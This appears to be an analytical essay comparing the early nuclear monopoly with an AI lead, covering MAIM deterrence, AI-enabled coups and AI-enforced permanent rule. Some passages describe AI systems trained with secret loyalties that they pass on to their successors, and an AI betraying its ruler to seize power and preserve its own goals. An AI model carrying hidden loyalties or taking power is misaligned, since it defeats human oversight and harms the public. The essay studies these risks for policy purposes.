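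American officials disagreed about how long their nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need up to twenty years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science, had told the Secretary of War in 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four years. Groves counted on a Soviet shortage of good uranium ore, but the Soviet Union seized uranium in Germany and mined poorer deposits in Eastern Europe. In July 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. It repeated this estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test and after an American aircraft had detected the fallout.

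Spies helped the Soviet Union to catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Historians usually estimate that spying saved one or two years, so without it the monopoly might have lasted five or six years. But the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium, and its first reactor able to do so in quantity didn't start until June 1948. In 1951 it tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design, which suggests that its scientists would have built a bomb without the stolen one.

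### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up the monopoly. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. If a government seized a plant on its territory, other countries would have clear warning well before it could build a weapon.

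The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying all atomic weapons before setting up controls, and keeping the veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It went no further, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

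The order of events was probably a harder problem than the veto, which got much of the attention. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union had to open its mines and factories while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check that other countries weren't arming. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he probably would not have accepted any plan that ended it.

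### Using the monopoly before it ended

From 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner for nuclear disarmament, argued that the West should use its advantage to press the Soviet Union to accept international control, and threaten war if it refused. He believed that only a world government could prevent nuclear war in the long run, and he hoped the Soviet Union would give way. In a private letter of May 1948 he accepted that such a war might ruin Western Europe but still thought it worth fighting.

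That November, in a talk at Westminster School in London, Russell said the choices were war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, war afterwards, or submission. Newspapers took this as a call to attack, which he denied. He wanted an ultimatum rather than a surprise attack, but in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted that he had been willing to go to war if the threat failed. He explained that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called.

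Others held similar views. In early 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in April 1948 that the West should threaten to destroy the Soviet Union's cities unless it left Berlin and eastern Germany. According to Life magazine, von Neumann still favoured an immediate attack in 1950.

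The military case was weak. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the bombing to kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but not to make the Soviet government surrender. The Soviet army could still have advanced quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East. The United States had cut its own forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million because voters wanted the soldiers home.

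President Truman also had moral objections. He told officials in 1948 that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. In 1950 he publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

The bomb did not work well as an unspoken threat either. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, at the height of the monopoly. The United States sent bombers to Britain, though none of them could carry atomic bombs, and supplied the city by air for almost a year.

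Some consequences of the monopoly outlasted it by decades, though it did not put one country in charge of the world. The United States had more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union until the late 1970s. The American promise to defend Western Europe, which became NATO in April 1949, relied partly on the bomb and is still in force. An American law of 1946 ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, which therefore built its own bomb and has kept nuclear weapons ever since. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

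### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that followers in the AI race threaten the leader, whereas Russell and Groves wanted the nuclear leader to threaten the follower. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack with nuclear weapons without suffering a devastating attack in return. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed in Time, the three suggest that AI may follow the same course as the bomb, from a destabilising pursuit of monopoly to stable deterrence.

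The argument runs as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons fast enough to overpower every rival, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals couldn't trust a promise to use it peacefully. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of it.
3. Advanced AI needs enormous data centres, which rivals can watch and damage.
4. A state that expects sabotage will therefore not make a bid for dominance in the first place.

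The threatened attacks escalate from covert sabotage of training runs to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a crude version of this standoff will arise by default. To make it safer, they want states to say which projects alarm them, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections. Their clearest red line is "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs does AI research with no people involved.

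The analogy with MAD is loose. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes MAIM as pre-emption and compares it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses the logic of MAD. Deterrence held in the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a first strike that works. In this respect the proposal is closer to Groves's memo than to MAD, although Groves wanted to preserve a monopoly and MAIM is meant to preserve a balance of power.

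### Seeing the threshold

A rival must detect a bid for superintelligence before it can stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that counting chips and data centres could miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials even though American intelligence had been watching Chinese AI for years. A rival could also see a bid where there is none. If China bought chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake the purchase for a surge towards superintelligence and attack.

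*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, adds that automation happens so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack. At Anthropic, AI took over about a quarter of research and development work within a few months, and it's hard to say which of those months should have triggered a Chinese attack. MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Baruch and Gromyko couldn't resolve a similar disagreement about what should come first.

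China may see American AI projects quite clearly. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, expects Chinese intelligence to follow technical work inside American laboratories, whose security probably can't keep it out. But it also notes that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might see the work clearly and still not be alarmed.

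Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between full automation and superintelligence, enough time to react. They add that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold.

The power grid is a favourable example, though, because everybody would notice a blackout across America. But a company whose AIs no longer needed supervision might look the same from outside as it had the week before.

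### Sabotage in time

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restore one saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

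Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Protecting a project against these threats would take time and money, which would slow the leader even if nobody attacked.

MIRI may be too quick to dismiss delay, because the leads in question are short. In the earlier example of two projects six months apart, with capability doubling every 0.6 months, a two-month setback to the leader would cut the largest gap from 1,024-fold to about 100-fold. A six-month setback would close the gap if the follower kept up its pace, but it might not, since in Gan's model a follower that relies on copying needs a year to catch a leader that has halted. Sabotage on both sides, as in the exercises, could also leave the lead unchanged.

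Stealing a rival's AI model might serve the same purpose as sabotaging it, with less destruction. A comment defending the paper, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, counts stealing a model's weights as a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. The Soviet Union narrowed its gap with the United States in a similar way in 1945, when it used its agents at Los Alamos to copy the bomb.

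All these methods get harder with time. In his thezvi blog post *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects human saboteurs to achieve less as AIs do more of the work and check it for errors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if covert methods stop working, only the threat of missiles remains, and relying on it would be dangerously unstable.

### Could the threat start a war?

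Mazarr thinks each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, unsure when the critical moment had come. He and two RAND colleagues foresaw a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers describes how this might go wrong. If the United States thinks China is about to attack its data centres, it has a reason to attack first, and China, knowing this, has a reason to attack even earlier.

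The leading country can also make threats. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. In that case MAIM wouldn't start a war, but it would fail to prevent capture.

History gives some support to this doubt. Mowshowitz points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons on the correct assumption that nobody would go far enough to stop it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless computing. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk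 if its rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already a possible cause of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. States that would attack anyway are less likely to start a wider war by mistake if they have agreed warnings and can begin with small acts of sabotage. A country with weak AI, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it could not sabotage or steal its rivals' models. They also say that sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who did it, since the leader still loses progress.

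This is a good argument if rivals really would attack. If they would otherwise have stayed passive, as governments often have, encouraging them to prepare attacks creates a new danger.

Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each spies on the other, keeps pace in AI and makes its society harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, so no single moment would give one side complete dominance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry resilient enough to discourage conflict. However, data centres that can survive an attack would protect a leader that is trying to take over as well as a peaceful one.

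### The bomb and AI compared

A nuclear test cannot be hidden for long. American aircraft detected fallout from the first Soviet test within a week, even though the CIA's estimate of when the Soviets would have a bomb was off by years. An intelligence explosion would produce no fallout, and a leader that kept its best systems to itself would hide most of the other evidence.

Followers catch up much faster in AI. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, while the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones. But the American nuclear arsenal grew slowly. Three years after its first test, the United States still had only about fifty bombs, because each one needed scarce uranium or plutonium. A company can copy a finished AI onto all its chips almost at once, so a few months of superiority in hacking or research might be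 more useful than the first few years of the nuclear monopoly were.

The two cases may differ most in how many people an attack would kill. In 1948 the United States could have tried to stop the Soviet bomb only through a war that would have killed enormous numbers of people and in which it might have lost Western Europe. A leader with far better AI might be able to disable a rival's data centres by hacking and kill hardly anyone, which would remove Truman's objection. But unlike the Soviet Union in 1948, China has nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear arsenal. If Fearon is right, an AI leader that attacked a nuclear-armed rival's data centres would have to fear nuclear retaliation.

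## Rule made permanent with AI

A leader that didn't dare attack a nuclear-armed rival could still use AI against its own people, and a leader that had already captured the transition could use it against everyone. Either would be trying to turn a brief advantage into rule that nobody could end. Past dictators also wanted permanent rule, and the reasons they failed suggest what AI would have to change.

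### Why dictators have lost power

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the question in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. In his account, totalitarian governments differ from ordinary tyrannies in trying to remake human nature, turning people with selfish concerns into willing servants. People don't want to change that much, so these governments threaten them and carry out the threats on a massive scale. They killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan thinks they could have kept power with a small fraction of that brutality, so a ruler who cared only about staying in office would have an easier task than Stalin, who also wanted to remake people.

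The main totalitarian regimes didn't last long. In extracts posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan points out that Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years, and that the Soviet Union and China became much milder after Stalin and Mao died. He asks whether totalitarianism is short-lived by nature or the world was lucky, in which case later rulers might learn to make it last longer.

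Death removes even a ruler whom nobody can overthrow, and the successor is often less fierce. Caplan argues that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers who like taking risks, so a country's prospects are bleak until the founding generation dies off. He makes this argument in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, a discussion of the forbidden book in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Where power depends on personal ties to a leader, the leader's death can end it at once. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, March 6, 2026* (2026) gives the example of Cyrus the Younger, whose rebellion ended when he died fighting his brother for the Persian throne in 401 BC, although his Greek mercenaries had beaten the troops facing them. But North Korea has handed power from father to son twice, so a regime can manage succession without new technology.

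Rulers also need other people to obey them. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the security forces let them pass. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the troops never stormed the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In lecture notes on dictatorship, Caplan says that very few dictatorships come close to having a single decision-maker. The exceptions he names are Stalin's Soviet Union, North Korea and the last years of Hitler's Germany.

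Foreign armies ended Hitler's rule in Germany and Pol Pot's in Cambodia. The example of freer countries works more slowly, by changing what people inside the regime believe. Alexander Yakovlev, a Communist Party official, spent ten years as the Soviet ambassador to Canada and then became one of the main architects of Gorbachev's reforms. Caplan argues that if totalitarian states let future leaders learn about freer countries, those leaders may lose faith in the system, but if they don't, the states may fall dangerously far behind their rivals.

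A world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger, and anything that helps with succession the main technological danger. Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. The chapter puts the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25% if it falls to one.

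These are guesses by one economist, Caplan, who says he has never lost a night's sleep over the prospect. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower than 5%, because most long-lasting regimes wouldn't be truly perpetual. Perpetual rule is a stricter standard than Caplan's thousand years. A later version of the profile puts the chance below 1%, based on a calculation it describes as highly simplified.

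The overview *Stable totalitarianism* stresses that the path to permanent rule involves several unlikely steps, such as taking over a great power and then entrenching the regime. Three independent steps with a 20% chance each would give a total of 0.8%. But the steps may not be independent, since AI that helped someone seize a country would probably also help them keep it. If the second and third steps each had a 60% chance once the first had happened, the total would be about 7%.

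### Taking power with fewer helpers

To seize a country today, a small group has to persuade many others to help, or at least stand aside. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove much of this need.

The most direct way is to replace soldiers, police and officials with AI systems built to obey whoever is at the top. The ruler would then no longer have to worry about them refusing an illegal order. The East German government had thousands of armed men in Leipzig, but with machines in their place, it would have needed only one person willing to give the order.

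A second possibility is that somebody who helps to develop an AI could give it a secret loyalty, training it to serve them while it appears to serve its users. If AI systems then do most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and every army or ministry that adopted the successors would be using AI with the same loyalty. Inspectors would have to detect the loyalty even though the AI had never yet acted on it.

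A few people might have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. The head of an AI company could have this access while the company kept its best model to itself. A president who had taken control of the leading project could also have it.

Although armies still consist mostly of people, AI wouldn't have to replace every soldier to carry out a coup, because plotters have often needed only a few battalions, provided the rest of the army hesitated. Holding the country afterwards is harder, since somebody has to collect taxes, run the power grid and distribute food. AI could take over the office work much sooner than the physical work, and in the meantime the new ruler would depend on people who could go on strike.

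The usual defences against a coup would also have less time to work. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while elections, courts and human discussion continue at their usual speed. They compare this to a century of normal progress with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

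MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want countries to prepare by spreading data centres and chip production across democracies and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend AI that refuses to help with coups, and audits for hidden loyalties. These measures would make a takeover harder but would do little about one that had already succeeded.

### A constitution that enforces itself

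The blogger Holden Karnofsky argued that advanced AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years, relying partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it. Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman then set out a fuller argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They conclude that institutions built on AGI could faithfully pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argue that this would be feasible but don't say that it is likely.

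The philosopher William MacAskill summarises the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) with the example of a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. It could proceed as follows:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution in detail and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It stores copies of that AGI in many places, so that no fire, war or earthquake can destroy them all.
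3. It builds police and military AIs that obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the text is unclear.
4. It has these AIs watch for anyone trying to build soldiers or police with other loyalties.
5. As the working AIs learn and change, it regularly reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals.

Storing the founders' minds along with a constitution's text would spare later judges from guessing what the founders meant. MacAskill compares it to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them. But founders can disagree with each other and change their minds. In 1791, two years after the American Constitution took effect, Madison thought it didn't allow a national bank and Hamilton thought it did. Madison later changed his mind, and as president he signed the charter of a second national bank in 1816. A regime that relied on a copy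 of Madison's mind from 1791 would still forbid a national bank today. The founders of a lasting order would therefore have to decide whose answer counted, and from what date.

Storage is the easy part, because errors in one digital copy can be fixed using the others. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of corruption each year. Once a year the copies are compared, and the majority version overwrites the rest. The original is lost only if most of the copies are corrupted in the same year.

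| Number of copies | Average time until the original is lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years |
| 3 | 3,400 years |
| 5 | 100,000 years |
| 7 | 2.9 million years |
| 9 | 82 million years |
| 11 | 2.3 billion years |

Each extra pair of copies makes the record last roughly 30 times as long, so a government could preserve its founding values almost indefinitely for very little money. This result depends heavily on the copies failing independently. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that something corrupts every copy at once, such as a flaw in the comparison software or a traitor with the right password, the record will last at most 10,000 years on average, however many copies there are. The main threat to the record would therefore be the people with permission to change it.

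The whole scheme needs much more than good storage:

- The AI has to pursue the goals its makers intended, including in situations they never imagined.
- The enforcers need enough power to stop any rebellion, and nobody inside the regime can have the means to build a rival force.
- The regime has to survive natural disasters and its own mistakes.
- No outside challenger can be strong enough to overthrow it. *AGI and Lock-in* imagines that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself.
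- Somebody with the power to do all this has to want it.

If all the conditions held, the causes that ended earlier regimes would mostly disappear. Loyal AI would replace the soldiers who might defect, and the stored AGI would make succession unnecessary. A ruler might also be able to stay in power personally. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

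Beliefs might stop changing as well. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents or governments might eventually be able to choose the preferences of human children. A dictator could then rule a population designed to sincerely approve of the regime. The regime would need no terror and little surveillance, so it wouldn't be totalitarian in Caplan's sense, but it could last longer than one that was.

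### From ten years to forever

A ruler wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes a world government whose leaders can secure their position for only ten years. They use those ten years to find a way to stay in power for another twenty, and the twenty to find a way to stay for forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it means the point of no return could come long before anyone can build a permanent regime.

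The idea works only if the risks shrink quickly enough. If the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each stage, they have a 35% chance of still being in charge after ten stages, or 10,230 years, and that chance falls towards zero as the stages continue. If the risk instead halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of never losing power is 81%. When the risks are independent, as in these examples, a regime has some chance of lasting forever only if the risks of all its future stages add up to a finite total.

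Some risks might well shrink over time. A regime could keep improving its surveillance and predictions, and MacAskill adds that new inventions would stop upsetting the political order once there was nothing important left to invent. Other risks, such as undiscovered faults in the AI or aliens, might never fall below a certain level. With a constant risk of one in a million a year, the regime would certainly end eventually, but on average it would last a million years.

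MacAskill expects leaders to have respectable reasons for taking the first step toward permanent rule. An intelligence explosion could make it easy to build terrible weapons, and the surveillance used to protect the public from them would also protect the government from public opposition. Caplan similarly fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday will become the excuse for a world government. 80,000 Hours disagrees with him about the remedy, because greater global unity might be the best way to deal with real dangers. Longer lives would also give rulers a selfish motive to stay in power, since someone who expects to live for a thousand years has far more to lose by retiring.

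### Lasting outcomes with no ruler

An order can last without anyone ruling it. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for an effect that could easily have turned out otherwise, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and predictably makes that future better or worse. Society can keep changing under such an effect. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might change completely over the centuries, but which of the two had won could still matter enormously.

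Countries could use AI to make a treaty permanent. If two powers each let the other verify that all their military and police AIs would uphold the treaty, neither could break it, even if a later government wanted to. Both might sign willingly to avoid an arms race or a war. Verification would be difficult because each side would have to determine the goals of the other's AIs from their inner workings, reliably enough to rule out a secret loyalty.

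A division of territory could last without enforcement if territory was much easier to defend than to conquer. Castles and trenches once gave defenders this advantage, but attackers always found ways to overcome them eventually. MacAskill thinks the advantage might be permanent between star systems. If it was, whoever settled a star first could keep it indefinitely, and the rule for allocating stars would permanently decide the balance of power. Under "finders keepers", the stars would go to whoever was strongest when settlement began, and in an auction they would go to whoever was richest. Settlement could happen soon after an intelligence explosion, because a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star in the galaxy.

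One precedent on Earth is the 1494 treaty in which Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the lands outside Europe along a line in the Atlantic. France, England and the Netherlands had no part in the treaty and ignored it, and by 1750 the two signatories had replaced it for South America. The treaty failed to lock in the division, but it gave Portugal a claim to the eastern part of what is now Brazil, and more than 200 million Brazilians speak Portuguese today.

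Even without a dictator, ordinary people could lock in their values unintentionally. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations who don't inherit all their parents' opinions. If parents and AI developers could choose the next generation's values, they might each choose values close to their own, and the morality of one decade could last for thousands of years.

### What could still go wrong for the ruler

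MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might give up power after long reflection, but he thinks this is less likely than it would be for someone who has to answer critics. He also worries that people who win contests for power tend to be unusually sadistic, narcissistic or ruthless. A zealot might even alter his own brain or code so that no evidence could change his beliefs.

A ruler who wants a permanent order has to give up the power to change the AI's instructions, because otherwise he, or whoever steals his password, can end the order at any time. But he would then live under a machine that he could never correct. Many dictators would presumably keep the override, and the lock-in would then last only until they changed their minds.

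Copies might also diverge, because thousands of AIs learning from different jobs would change in different ways. Resetting them to the original solves this, but it erases what they have learned, and an original from 2030 might not understand the world of 2530. The regime could teach a fresh copy about the modern world, ask for its verdict and then delete it, but whoever wrote the lessons could influence the verdict.

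Another weakness of copying a person is that the copies inherit the person's character. Stalin had most members of the 1934 Central Committee shot. If copies of him governed together, they would agree about Marxism, but it's hard to see why they would trust one another.

The AI's loyalty is probably the weakest part of the plan. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power also makes it very easy for the AI to seize power for itself, because the plotter has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to control it. The plotter has to hide the plot from most of the officials and rival agencies that a normal government can use to check its AI systems.

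The risk that an AI would betray the ruler it served is a strong reason for a sane person not to attempt such a coup, but somewhat weaker evidence that the world would escape lock-in. The AI could use the same methods to store its own goals, copy itself and defend itself, so a permanent order might remain after the ruler was gone.

Nobody can wait long enough to check whether a regime is permanent. Surviving a century would be weak evidence about the next thousand years. A regime with a 3% chance of falling each year has about a 5% chance of surviving a hundred years, so a few very fragile regimes would reach that age and look as stable as a permanent one.

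Ord, in a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, judges a regime by its effect on humanity's prospects. A dystopia is an existential catastrophe in his sense if it leaves people much more likely to go extinct or collapse afterwards than to recover, even if it doesn't last for millions of years. If it ends and leaves their chances intact, it was a dark age. This is a better definition because it doesn't require the regime to last forever, but people living under the regime would find it hard to apply.

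### When the leader is only months ahead

Most of the plan for permanent rule doesn't depend on a long lead over other AI developers. The table sorts the plan's main requirements by what would happen if the lead lasted about six months.

| Requirement | With a lead of about six months |
|---|---|
| Seizing control at home | Possible, since coups take days or weeks |
| Copying and storing the chosen values | Possible, since it takes little time or money |
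| Making sure the AI is loyal | Depends on understanding AI, but haste makes hidden faults more likely |
| Replacing most soldiers and workers with robots | Probably too slow, though it can wait if people obey in the meantime |
| Solving succession | Not needed for decades if the ruler is healthy |
| Removing foreign challengers | Fails unless the leader disables them quickly or they accept a treaty |
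| Taking most of the resources in space | Fails unless others stay out |

Ruling the world therefore depends much more on the length of the lead than ruling one country does. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to make one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others, because even a small lead could soon become decisive when growth keeps accelerating. But Kokotajlo found that a leader can get further ahead in capability without getting more months ahead. To rule the world, the leader would have to disarm its rivals, some of which have nuclear weapons, before they reached its present level.

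A ruler who wants only one country could be stopped by his own soldiers, officials and voters, who don't have AI laboratories. Two of the routes in *AI-enabled coups* require hardly any lead over foreign developers. A president could replace officials with obedient AI that was no better than other countries' AI, and someone with the right job at an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to him. Exclusive access to advanced AI is the only route that clearly closes when others catch up, and the coup may already have happened by then.

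Foreign rivals could later match the regime's technology and still be unable to overthrow it. North Korea is poor and technologically backward, but nobody has invaded it since it acquired nuclear weapons. Freer countries might also have less influence on the regime. In Caplan's dilemma, a closed state has to educate its future leaders about the outside world to keep up with other countries. A state that could buy or copy foreign AI might keep up without sending anyone abroad.

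The rapid spread of AI makes it hard for one actor to capture the world, but it would also give every other government the same tools. 80,000 Hours notes that a totalitarian regime could escape comparison with free countries if it ruled the whole world or if every other government were totalitarian too. Caplan's estimate of 0.1% for a world that keeps its independent countries concerns a single world government, so it has little bearing on a world of many separate dictatorships. If AI made coups easy everywhere, every country could become a dictatorship without the number of countries changing.
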